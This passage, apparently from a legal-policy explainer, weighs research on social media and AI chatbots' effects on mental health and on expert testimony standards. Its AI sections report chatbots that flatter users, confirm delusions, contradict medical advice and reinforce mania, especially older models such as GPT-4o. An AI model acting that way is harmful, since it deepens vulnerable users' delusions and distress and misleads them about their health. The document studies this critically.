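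This is compatible with a small average effect. The 38,000 extra cases in the worked example are 3.8 percent of heavy users, so heavy use could cause all of them and leave the other 96 percent unharmed. In that case, a law that cut everyone's use by 20 minutes might help very few of the people at risk, and legislators would do better to find out what distinguishes those people from other users.

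## Judging experiments: what happens when people stop using social media

In the largest trials that randomly assigned people to stop using social media, those who gave up Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better on average. But most participants in such trials have been adults, while the lawsuits mostly concern children and teenagers.

### Paying people to quit

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials from the weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent of each group $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest, the control group, received $25 for staying off for the first week only, so the trials measured the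 effect of five extra weeks away.

Before and after the experiment, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index. Quitting Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations and quitting Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by an average of about 0.27 standard deviations.

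Quitting Facebook lowered scores for depression alone by 0.039 standard deviations. If one in ten users scores above a cut-off for depression and quitting lowers everyone's score by that amount, the share above the cut-off falls to about 9.3 percent, which is about 7,000 fewer people per million users. This is only a guide to scale, because participants answered one question about feeling depressed and the trial did not record diagnoses.

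The Instagram result is less secure. Its *p*-value is 0.016 when considered alone, but the researchers had planned to test 61 outcomes, most of them political. After they corrected for that number, the value rose to 0.14, above their threshold of 0.05.

Lawyers for young women will probably cite the result for women aged 18 to 24, among whom quitting Instagram improved the index by 0.111, more than twice the estimate for any other group. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups were not quite significant (*p* = 0.062). Their earlier work is another reason for caution. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), a smaller Facebook trial, found that people who had felt worse at the start benefited more from quitting, but the 2025 trials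 found no significant difference of that kind.

Allcott and colleagues also calculated what they would have concluded from the same participants without an experiment. They compared heavier users with lighter ones, and compared the same users at different times. Both methods produced errors in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. An expert who relies on surveys, even surveys that follow the same people, should explain why their estimates would be more accurate.

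### What a quitting trial leaves out

Experiments on quitting Instagram can't use a placebo, so people who have read that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. Having the control group quit for a week reduced this problem, since everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. But participants still knew whether they had quit for one week or six, and the six-week group earned $125 more, which might itself have improved their mood.

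The participants also replaced one app with another. Phone-tracking data showed that people who gave up Instagram spent about as much time on their phones as before. Those who gave up Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day but cut their total app use by only 9 minutes. The trials therefore largely compare each platform with its rivals. That comparison is useful in a lawsuit over Instagram's design, but a trial in which people switched from Instagram to TikTok would find no effect if the two were equally harmful.

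Experiments on quitting also don't directly measure the effects of starting. A girl who develops an eating disorder after joining Instagram at 13 may not recover during five weeks away from it at 20, so a trial that found no benefit would not show that the company caused no harm. Someone who feels better during a break may be enjoying the novelty, and the improvement could fade.

Haidt's objection to surveys of individuals applies to these trials too. When one person quits, her friends stay online, so the trials could understate the benefit of taking everyone off social media.

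Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited to the 2025 trials completed them. Participants had to be willing to leave the platform for $25 a week, and people who use it compulsively may be the least likely to agree, so the trials may have missed the users whom the plaintiffs describe as addicted.

### When a whole college joined Facebook

Facebook's early expansion provides a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some groups and not others. The company opened its site to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health.

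Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises by 0.10 standard deviations at a college that gets Facebook, and by 0.015 over the same months at a college that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.085 standard deviations, which is also what they found across all the colleges. They equate it to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25 percent. Among the students most at risk of mental illness, diagnoses of depression and use of antidepressants also rose.

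The method assumes that the colleges would have followed similar trends without Facebook. This may not hold, because Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and pressure on their students may have been growing anyway. Braghieri and colleagues allowed for steady differences in trend. They also compared students at the same college who had different lengths of access, a comparison that does not depend on that assumption. A post on a statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), criticizes much of the field for "hopeless confounding" but counts this study among the few whose design may support causal conclusions.

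The result is about 40 percent larger than the 2025 Facebook estimate. One possible reason is that whole colleges joined at once, so the study captured the effect of friends' use as well as a student's own. The study also covered only students and a very different product.

That last difference matters in court because a study of Facebook before it had a news feed cannot show that a modern recommendation algorithm harms anyone. Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. The effects were larger among students who lived off campus and might have felt left out, and the researchers found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use was responsible. A company could therefore argue that the harm came from what other students posted, not from a design feature, and Section 230 may protect it from liability for those posts.

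The researchers also estimate that Facebook's arrival explains about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they say this depends on "relatively strong assumptions." The figure should carry much less weight than the 0.085 estimate because it applies the early site's effect to years in which both the product and its users changed.

### First results from Australia

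Australia's minimum age law is closer to the policy many legislators are considering, because it applies to teenagers and their friends at the same time. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts.

eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again about three months later. According to its report *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Sleep quality, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change.

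The survey could not have shown that social media was never the problem, although opponents of the law could cite this result as proof. Account ownership fell by only about 10 percentage points, so if losing an account improved a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across all children would rise by about 0.01. A survey of this size can reliably detect a change of roughly 0.1, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between each child's two scores. Even the full sample of about 4,000 children could not detect a change of 0.01.

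Many children who lost accounts probably kept watching too. In its summary of the findings, eSafety reports that more than 81 percent still used at least one restricted platform, compared with almost 86 percent before. Half of the children who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

The survey also had no comparison group. Children reported doing more homework after the law took effect, but the first round overlapped with the summer holidays and the second took place during term. That difference in timing could also hide or mimic an effect of the law on mood.

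Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a legal cut-off with people just above it. Teenagers just over 16 can serve as a comparison group because they are much like those just under 16 but aren't covered by the law. Among 408 adolescents followed up after about three months, the researchers found no clear difference in social media use between those just below the age cut-off and those just above it.

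Barnes and colleagues could have missed a substantial effect, however, because they had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, not a much smaller one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, which is consistent with a modest effect. The split by age was also imprecise, since teenagers who had just turned 16 at the follow-up had been 15, and subject to the law, when it began. The main outcome was social media use, so the study does not test whether the law improved mental health.

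A survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) was more favourable. Most Australian parents and children reported positive outcomes for children's mental health, even though half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts. In the regulator's survey, only 11.5 percent of children said the law had affected them positively, while 65.4 percent said it had made no difference. Families asked whether a famous law has helped may give their opinion of the law instead of describing its effects. Asking the same questions about mood before and after the law takes effect, without mentioning it, is safer.

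Both research teams planned further surveys for late 2026, and the regulator's evaluation continues until the end of 2027. The later results will be informative about mental health only if the platforms remove many more accounts.

### How the same kind of trial produces opposite summaries

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson's meta-analysis of social media experiments found no reliable effect on mental health. But Haidt, his colleague Zach Rausch and others reanalysed the evidence and found that people benefited from longer breaks.

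Much of the disagreement is about whether to include trials of very short breaks in the average. Haidt and Rausch argue that people may feel worse at first, as they would in withdrawal. A one-day trial of giving up cigarettes might similarly suggest that smoking calms people. If five one-day trials found that quitting social media lowered well-being by 0.1, and five month-long trials found that it raised well-being by 0.2, the average would be a benefit of 0.05, although no trial found an effect close to that.

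Separating the trials by length is sensible, but Haidt and Rausch did so after the results were known, when researchers can choose the dividing line that suits them. Longer trials may also differ from shorter ones in who takes part, how much participants are paid and what they have to give up. To test the withdrawal theory properly, researchers would randomly assign people to breaks of one day, one week and one month, and measure everyone's mood throughout.

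Alongside the 2025 trials, Allcott and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, counting only those in which people abstained for at least a week. Seven qualified, and 26 related experiments did not. The average benefit in the seven was 0.11, which supports Haidt and Rausch's view that longer breaks help. But the 2025 trials had the longest break and found smaller effects. Publication bias may have inflated the earlier average, or the control group's own week off may have reduced the later estimates. Either way, the benefit does not simply grow with the length of the break.

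The average effect also depends on how researchers weight the trials. The largest of the seven earlier estimates, 0.47, came from a trial of 140 people. In the 2025 Facebook trial, 17,802 people completed the final survey. The average of these two trials is 0.27 if they are weighted equally and 0.06 if they are weighted by size. Many meta-analysts use "random-effects" models, which assume that the true effect varies between trials and so give small trials more influence than weighting by size would. That assumption is often realistic, but it makes the average more vulnerable to publication bias. Weighting all seven earlier trials and the two from 2025 by size gives an average of about 0.06.

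Ferguson's "no reliable effect" is compatible with a benefit of 0.06, since an average too imprecise to rule out zero may also be too imprecise to rule out a benefit that small. The best current estimate is therefore that adults who quit one platform for several weeks feel very slightly better. The effect on a 13-year-old remains unsettled because neither side's average measures it well.

### What expert panels add

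A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. The committee did not conclude that social media is harmless, and its report predates the 2025 trials and the Australian law.

In 2025, Valerio Capraro and colleagues published a consensus survey in which more than 120 researchers judged claims about smartphones, social media and adolescent mental health. Nearly all accepted carefully worded statements, for example that social media use may be associated with body dissatisfaction among girls. They also agreed that the evidence for age limits and school phone bans was preliminary.

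One objection to the survey is about who took part. An early version, cited by Allcott and colleagues, lists Haidt, Rausch and Twenge among its authors, and the survey omits the views of any researchers who declined to join. The wording is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the survey in court, because a researcher who thinks social media is dangerous and one who thinks it mostly harmless can both agree that it "may be associated" with a harm. They are agreeing about a correlation, and their agreement adds no data to the studies they have all read. The survey could help a judge see whether an expert's opinion is eccentric, but a plaintiff could not use it to establish general causation.

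### Meta's own experiment

Companies can run experiments that outsiders cannot, and litigation can make the results public. Six school districts are suing Meta and other platforms in federal court. Their *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) alleges that people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a Meta study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the project without publishing the findings. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

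According to the districts' lawyers, Meta's staff worried that bad publicity about the company influenced participants' answers. This concern is fair, but it applies to almost every trial in which people know they have quit. It is a better reason to run an improved experiment than to say nothing about the results.

Even if the allegation is true, one more week-long trial would barely change the estimate of Facebook's effect. The study is stronger evidence of what Meta knew, which matters for a claim that the company failed to warn its users. To use it as evidence of causation, the districts would need to show how many people took part, what the comparison group did and how large the difference was. They should also ask for Meta's other unpublished experiments, including any that found no harm, because lawyers who select only the damaging documents bias the evidence in the same way that selective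 publication does.

Meta also helped run the 2025 trials, and several of its employees are co-authors. But the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. A regulator who wants reliable experiments from a company could insist on the same terms before the study begins.

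## What studies of AI use have found

Researchers have tested chatbots in randomised trials, but mostly for their effects on mood, loneliness and attachment. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect a modest effect on psychosis, so the evidence for the most serious allegations comes from hospital records, case reports and counts by AI companies. The table grades the evidence on each alleged harm by how well it shows that chatbots are the cause.

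| Alleged harm | Best evidence | How well it shows causation |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment to a chatbot | A large randomised trial of one design feature | Fairly well, over four weeks |
| Loneliness | Short trials, and surveys lasting a year | Poorly |
| Learning less from schoolwork | A classroom experiment | Fairly well, for one kind of chatbot |
| Losing skills already learned | Self-reports and short laboratory tasks | Very poorly |
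| Worsening of existing delusions | Hospital records, case reports and chat logs | Poorly, though it is plausible |
| New psychosis in healthy people | A few case reports | Very poorly |
| Suicide | Company counts and tests of chatbots' replies | Very poorly |

### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

The loneliness study that Florida's lawyers cite, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

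Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would be without it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year might explain both changes.

Participants chose how long to talk each day, so the link between heavy use and loneliness that Florida's lawyers cite does not come from the random assignment. Those who talked longer also depended more on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the team's preregistered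 research questions, which concern the assigned voices and topics, not the time people spent talking.

The results for the assigned groups are also hard to trust. Fang's team reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had talked for the same amount of time. But the voices led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. If lonely people tend to talk longer, someone who types for six minutes is lonelier than most text users, while someone who talks to the expressive voice for six minutes is typical of that group. Comparing the two would make the voice look protective even if it had no effect on loneliness. Comparing the whole groups, regardless of time spent, avoids this problem. The team has since revised the paper under a slightly longer title, so an expert who relies on the assigned groups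 should cite the current version.

Participants also used ChatGPT far less than the plaintiffs did. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, allegedly spent about 14 hours a day on it.

### Attachment and loneliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) isolated a single design feature, the model's warmth, to make the kind of comparison needed to support a claim about design. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, to produce five versions. The warmest simulated emotions, talked about itself and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. In one trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten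 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, 1,506 others had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those who had a warm version scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than those who had a cold one. But their enjoyment faded. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people keep wanting something that they like less and less.

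That comparison goes further than this evidence supports. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sorry to lose something without being dependent on it. The trial is good evidence that a company can increase attachment by making a model warmer, at least up to a point, since attachment peaked with a moderately warm version. It is not evidence of injury, because finding no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health after four weeks of conversation is different from finding harm.

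Two other results bear on the lawsuits against OpenAI. Giving the model access to a user's earlier conversations did not detectably change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, although plaintiffs list ChatGPT's memory among its dangerous features. The researchers did not test whether memory sustains a delusion. The topic of conversation, which users usually choose, affected reliance on the chatbot more than the model's warmth, which the company controls. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, while the warm versions added 2.7 points.

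Two smaller trials compared chatbots with something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

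The other trial involved 296 first-year university students. For two weeks, each student texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. The researchers stress that they did not find that chatbots make people lonelier. The scientific paper, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, describes the result as "initial evidence."

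Neither trial could rule out a small effect. With about 90 to 100 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones if they adjust for starting scores. A difference of 0.4 is several times the benefit adults get from quitting Facebook. Both trials also lasted only a few weeks and assigned participants a daily task, which differs from choosing to talk to a chatbot every night because nobody else is awake.

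Surveys cover longer periods, but it is again hard to tell whether AI use or the harm came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being because it displaces time with other people. Their data support this only weakly. Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second (a standardised coefficient of −0.03, *p* = 0.51). The link appears only when they include chatbot use at the second survey, which they measured at the same time as well-being and time spent with others. The same pattern would appear if users became depressed, stopped seeing friends and talked to a chatbot instead.

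The link is also small. For each one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use, Zhang and colleagues attribute a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations to reduced contact with people. Because 63 percent of the original participants did not return, this estimate could be too high or too low if the people chatbots harmed most were more or less likely than others to return.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Folk told 404 Media that the relationship between chatbot use and loneliness runs in both directions. He declined to call it a "spiral," because something else in people's lives might be making them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots.

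The trials therefore suggest that a few minutes a day with a chatbot does not make the average adult much lonelier. They do not show how chatbots affect teenagers or people who talk to an AI companion for hours.

### Learning and lost skills

Florida's lawyers allege that users have lost critical thinking skills, but experiments provide more evidence about skills that students fail to acquire. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved more practice problems than classmates who had no chatbot, but did worse in a later exam that everyone took without help. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers, and did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a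 chatbot.

The study comparing two chatbots is better evidence than brain recordings of people writing with ChatGPT, because it measured what students could do afterwards without the tool. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so the study can also attribute differences in results to a design feature. A school could reasonably use it to choose a tutoring product.

The experiment does not show that anyone lost a skill. Students who copy an answer miss a chance to learn, as they would if they copied from a friend, but they could presumably still learn the material later. The result therefore does little to support Florida's allegation, which concerns skills that users already had.

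### Delusions

Psychiatrists have described individual patients, and the cases differ in when the illness began. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had already been diagnosed with psychosis and had been on medication for six weeks when he began spending most evenings with an AI. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) attribute the mania of a man in his 30s to a substance. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice.

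Only the first of these cases could support a claim that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The most systematic data come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Researchers searched the records for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI," and three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis. They classified 28 patients, or 0.013 percent of everyone who received care, as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without any apparent effect on their illness, according to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis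 in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study.

Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. People with psychosis often build delusions around the technology of their time, so a lawyer cannot infer that a chatbot contributed to a delusion just because the delusion is about AI.

The 0.013 percent figure is a poor measure of how often chatbots contribute to psychosis. The researchers could find only patients whose doctors had written something about AI, and many doctors probably never asked. The denominator also includes people who came for depression, anxiety and other conditions. It would therefore be unsound to reassure the public with the rate or alarm it with the 28 cases.

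Vanderbilt's raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64 percent of the 28 cases and had rarely set off new ones. They also found that 61 percent of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. This would be consistent with the first finding if the chatbot became involved after symptoms had begun but before the patient reached a hospital. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in this early stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. The share of first episodes may also be high because they usually occur in young adults, who use chatbots more than older people, or because doctors take a fuller history when they meet a patient for the first time.

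Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. That period makes up about 57 percent of the study, so about 16 cases would have fallen there if they were evenly spread. GPT-4o may have contributed to the increase, but ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users during those years, and news reports about "AI psychosis" gave doctors a reason to start asking about it. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether cases rose faster among users of GPT-4o than among users of less flattering models.

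John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of patients with AI-related psychosis after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience counts against a very large effect but not a small one. If a clinic normally sees about 100 new patients with psychosis a year, the number will vary by about ten from year to year by chance, so the staff would not notice five extra.

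Evidence about how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion is somewhat stronger. An analysis of delusional users' conversations found that chatbots often reinforced their beliefs, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. Because everyone in the analysis was already delusional, it can't show how many people have similar conversations and stay well.

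Experiments on sycophancy fill part of this gap. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to either a flattering or a non-flattering AI about personal conflicts. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. This supports the first step of the "echo chamber" theory in Brooks's complaint, that agreement makes people more certain. But overconfidence after a quarrel is common and much less severe than psychosis.

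### Suicide and what company counts can show

The most often quoted figures about chatbots and suicide come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The 0.07 percent that Brooks's lawyers cite comes from the same announcement and covers possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company also estimated that 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one category, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

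ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that 0.15 percent of them, the share with signs of suicidal planning, is 1.2 million people. ChatGPT had passed one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the percentages had stayed the same, at least 1.5 million people would now show signs of suicidal planning, and at least 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

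These totals are large because ChatGPT has so many users. Determining whether it contributes to suicidal thinking first requires knowing how many of the same people would be planning suicide in a given week without it. Suppose that 1 percent of adults have one such episode in a year. If episodes last two weeks, about 0.06 percent of people will have one that overlaps any given week (1 percent × 3 ÷ 52). If they last eight weeks, the share is about 0.17 percent. OpenAI's 0.15 percent could therefore be more than double the background rate or slightly below it, depending on how long episodes last.

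Comparing the company's figure with the true background rate would not show whether ChatGPT harms users either. The figure is too low because many suicidal people never mention suicide to a chatbot. Others may turn to ChatGPT because they are in crisis, which would raise the rate among its users even if it helped all of them.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of the others, or about 300 people, it would flag about 700 in total. That is 0.07 percent of all users, and about 43 percent of those flagged would be false alarms.

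The counts still show that a company knows many vulnerable people use its product, which may matter to a claim that it failed to warn them. They could also show whether a safety change works, if the company first gave the change to a random half of users and applied the same detection system to both halves. OpenAI cautions that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, so a fall in the published percentage would not by itself prove an improvement.

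OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, has similar limits. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2 percent talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average could be this low even if a troubled minority used ChatGPT heavily. If 2 percent of teenagers used it for three hours every day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would be about 13 minutes.

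OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The company presents this as a sign that its measures work, but many long conversations would have ended in those five minutes anyway. Finding out how many would require a comparison group that received no reminder.

Outside testers can check how a chatbot behaves, but not how it affects its users. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, created more than a dozen test accounts and found that ChatGPT's teen mode often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably finished before the parental controls became active, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media answered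 that some of the accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to be active. If the testers are right, parents may have been relying on a safeguard that often failed, but the tests don't show that this harmed any child.

### Chatbots as therapy

Anyone weighing a restriction on chatbots also needs to know their benefits. A meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect, according to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026). Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so the lack of a significant long-term effect may reflect a shortage of data. Another meta-analysis found that chatbots reduced symptoms but did not significantly improve overall well-being.

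Trials of harm and trials of benefit have mostly tested different products. Evaluations suggest that Woebot and Wysa, two apps that offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, help their users, but *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* describes the evidence even for purpose-built apps of this kind as preliminary. A litigant therefore could not use a trial of Woebot to defend ChatGPT, or a delusion that ChatGPT reinforced as evidence against a therapy app.

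*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports surveys from Germany, Britain and the United States in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents used general chatbots for their mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. A rule that stopped ChatGPT from discussing emotional problems would affect these people, including those with no access to a therapist. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots might help prevent suicide. Users' claims that a chatbot saved them deserve the same caution as claims that one caused a death, because neither has a comparison group.

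### Evidence about models that no longer exist

Companies replace their models faster than researchers can study them. Vanderbilt's researchers published their findings in October 2026, more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4o and after it had removed the model from the ChatGPT app. A model's name also may not identify the version people were using. On one of OpenAI's tests of difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27 percent of the time, and the October version did so 92 percent of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations and designed the automated scoring, but the change is large enough that an expert who cites "a study of GPT-5" should give the version's date.

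Which version of a chatbot someone uses can also depend on what they pay. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT. It reported that all three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, but that GPT-5 did better than the free version.

Transluce, an AI research organisation, has made the broadest comparison of old and new models. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions released since May 2024. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model. For the older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69 to 82 percent. Transluce made many of the invented users deliberately difficult, so these percentages are not estimates of how often the models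 reinforce delusions or mania in real users.

How much studies of a withdrawn model matter depends on the legal question. If a man alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his delusions in May 2025, studies of GPT-4o are the relevant ones, and OpenAI can't rebut them by showing that its current model is safer. The newer model may even help his case, because it suggests that a company can build a chatbot that flatters less. A regulator who wants to change today's ChatGPT has to show that the current model still behaves in the ways that made the old one dangerous.

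Researchers can connect the two by measuring the same behaviour in both models. Kirk and colleagues did part of this by rating the relationship-seeking behaviour of 100 released models on the same scale as the versions in their trial. The typical model from 2025 fell a little over a quarter of the way from the unaltered Llama model to the warmest version. A regulator could rate a new model in the same way and use the trial to estimate how much attachment it would produce. The estimate assumes that warmth has the same effect in every model, which becomes less certain as models differ in other ways, such as memory or persuasiveness.

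Transluce could test the withdrawn model GPT-4o only through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and the consumer app may have had different instructions and safeguards. For current models, Transluce found that apps were not generally safer than the developer versions, except that they displayed banners with sources of help. This finding makes tests through the developer interface more credible, but it does not show that the same was true of GPT-4o in 2025. A court that expects to need such evidence could order the company early in a case to preserve the model and the instructions, memory settings and safety filters used for the plaintiff's account. Experts for both sides could then run the plaintiff's messages through that system and compare its replies with those of a version adjusted to disagree.

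## Deciding whether an expert may testify

Whether a jury hears an expert testify that chatbots can cause psychosis may depend on the court. Jacob Irwin's suit is in a California state court, which uses a test called *Sargon*, while federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

### The federal and California tests

Under Rule 702, a judge first asks whether the witness is qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must then help the jury with a question in the case, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods. Finally, the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts. A psychiatrist who uses a sound method for reviewing studies could still fail this last step by leaving out those that found no harm.

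Federal judges assess an expert's methods using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Supreme Court case about a morning-sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers, whether any standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. An expert can fall short on one of these and still testify.

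An amendment to Rule 702 that took effect in December 2023 states that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. This was already the law, but many judges had been leaving jurors to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly, which the committee that drafted the amendment called a mistake. The standard applies to the expert's reliability, so a judge who thinks a conclusion is probably wrong should still admit it if the expert reached it by reliable means.

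California's test comes from *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant company claimed it would have become a world leader if the university had not mishandled a clinical trial, and its expert put the lost profits as high as a billion dollars. The state's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of that estimate. According to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's summary, a judge should exclude an opinion if it is based on a type of material that experts could not reasonably rely on, if the material does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative.

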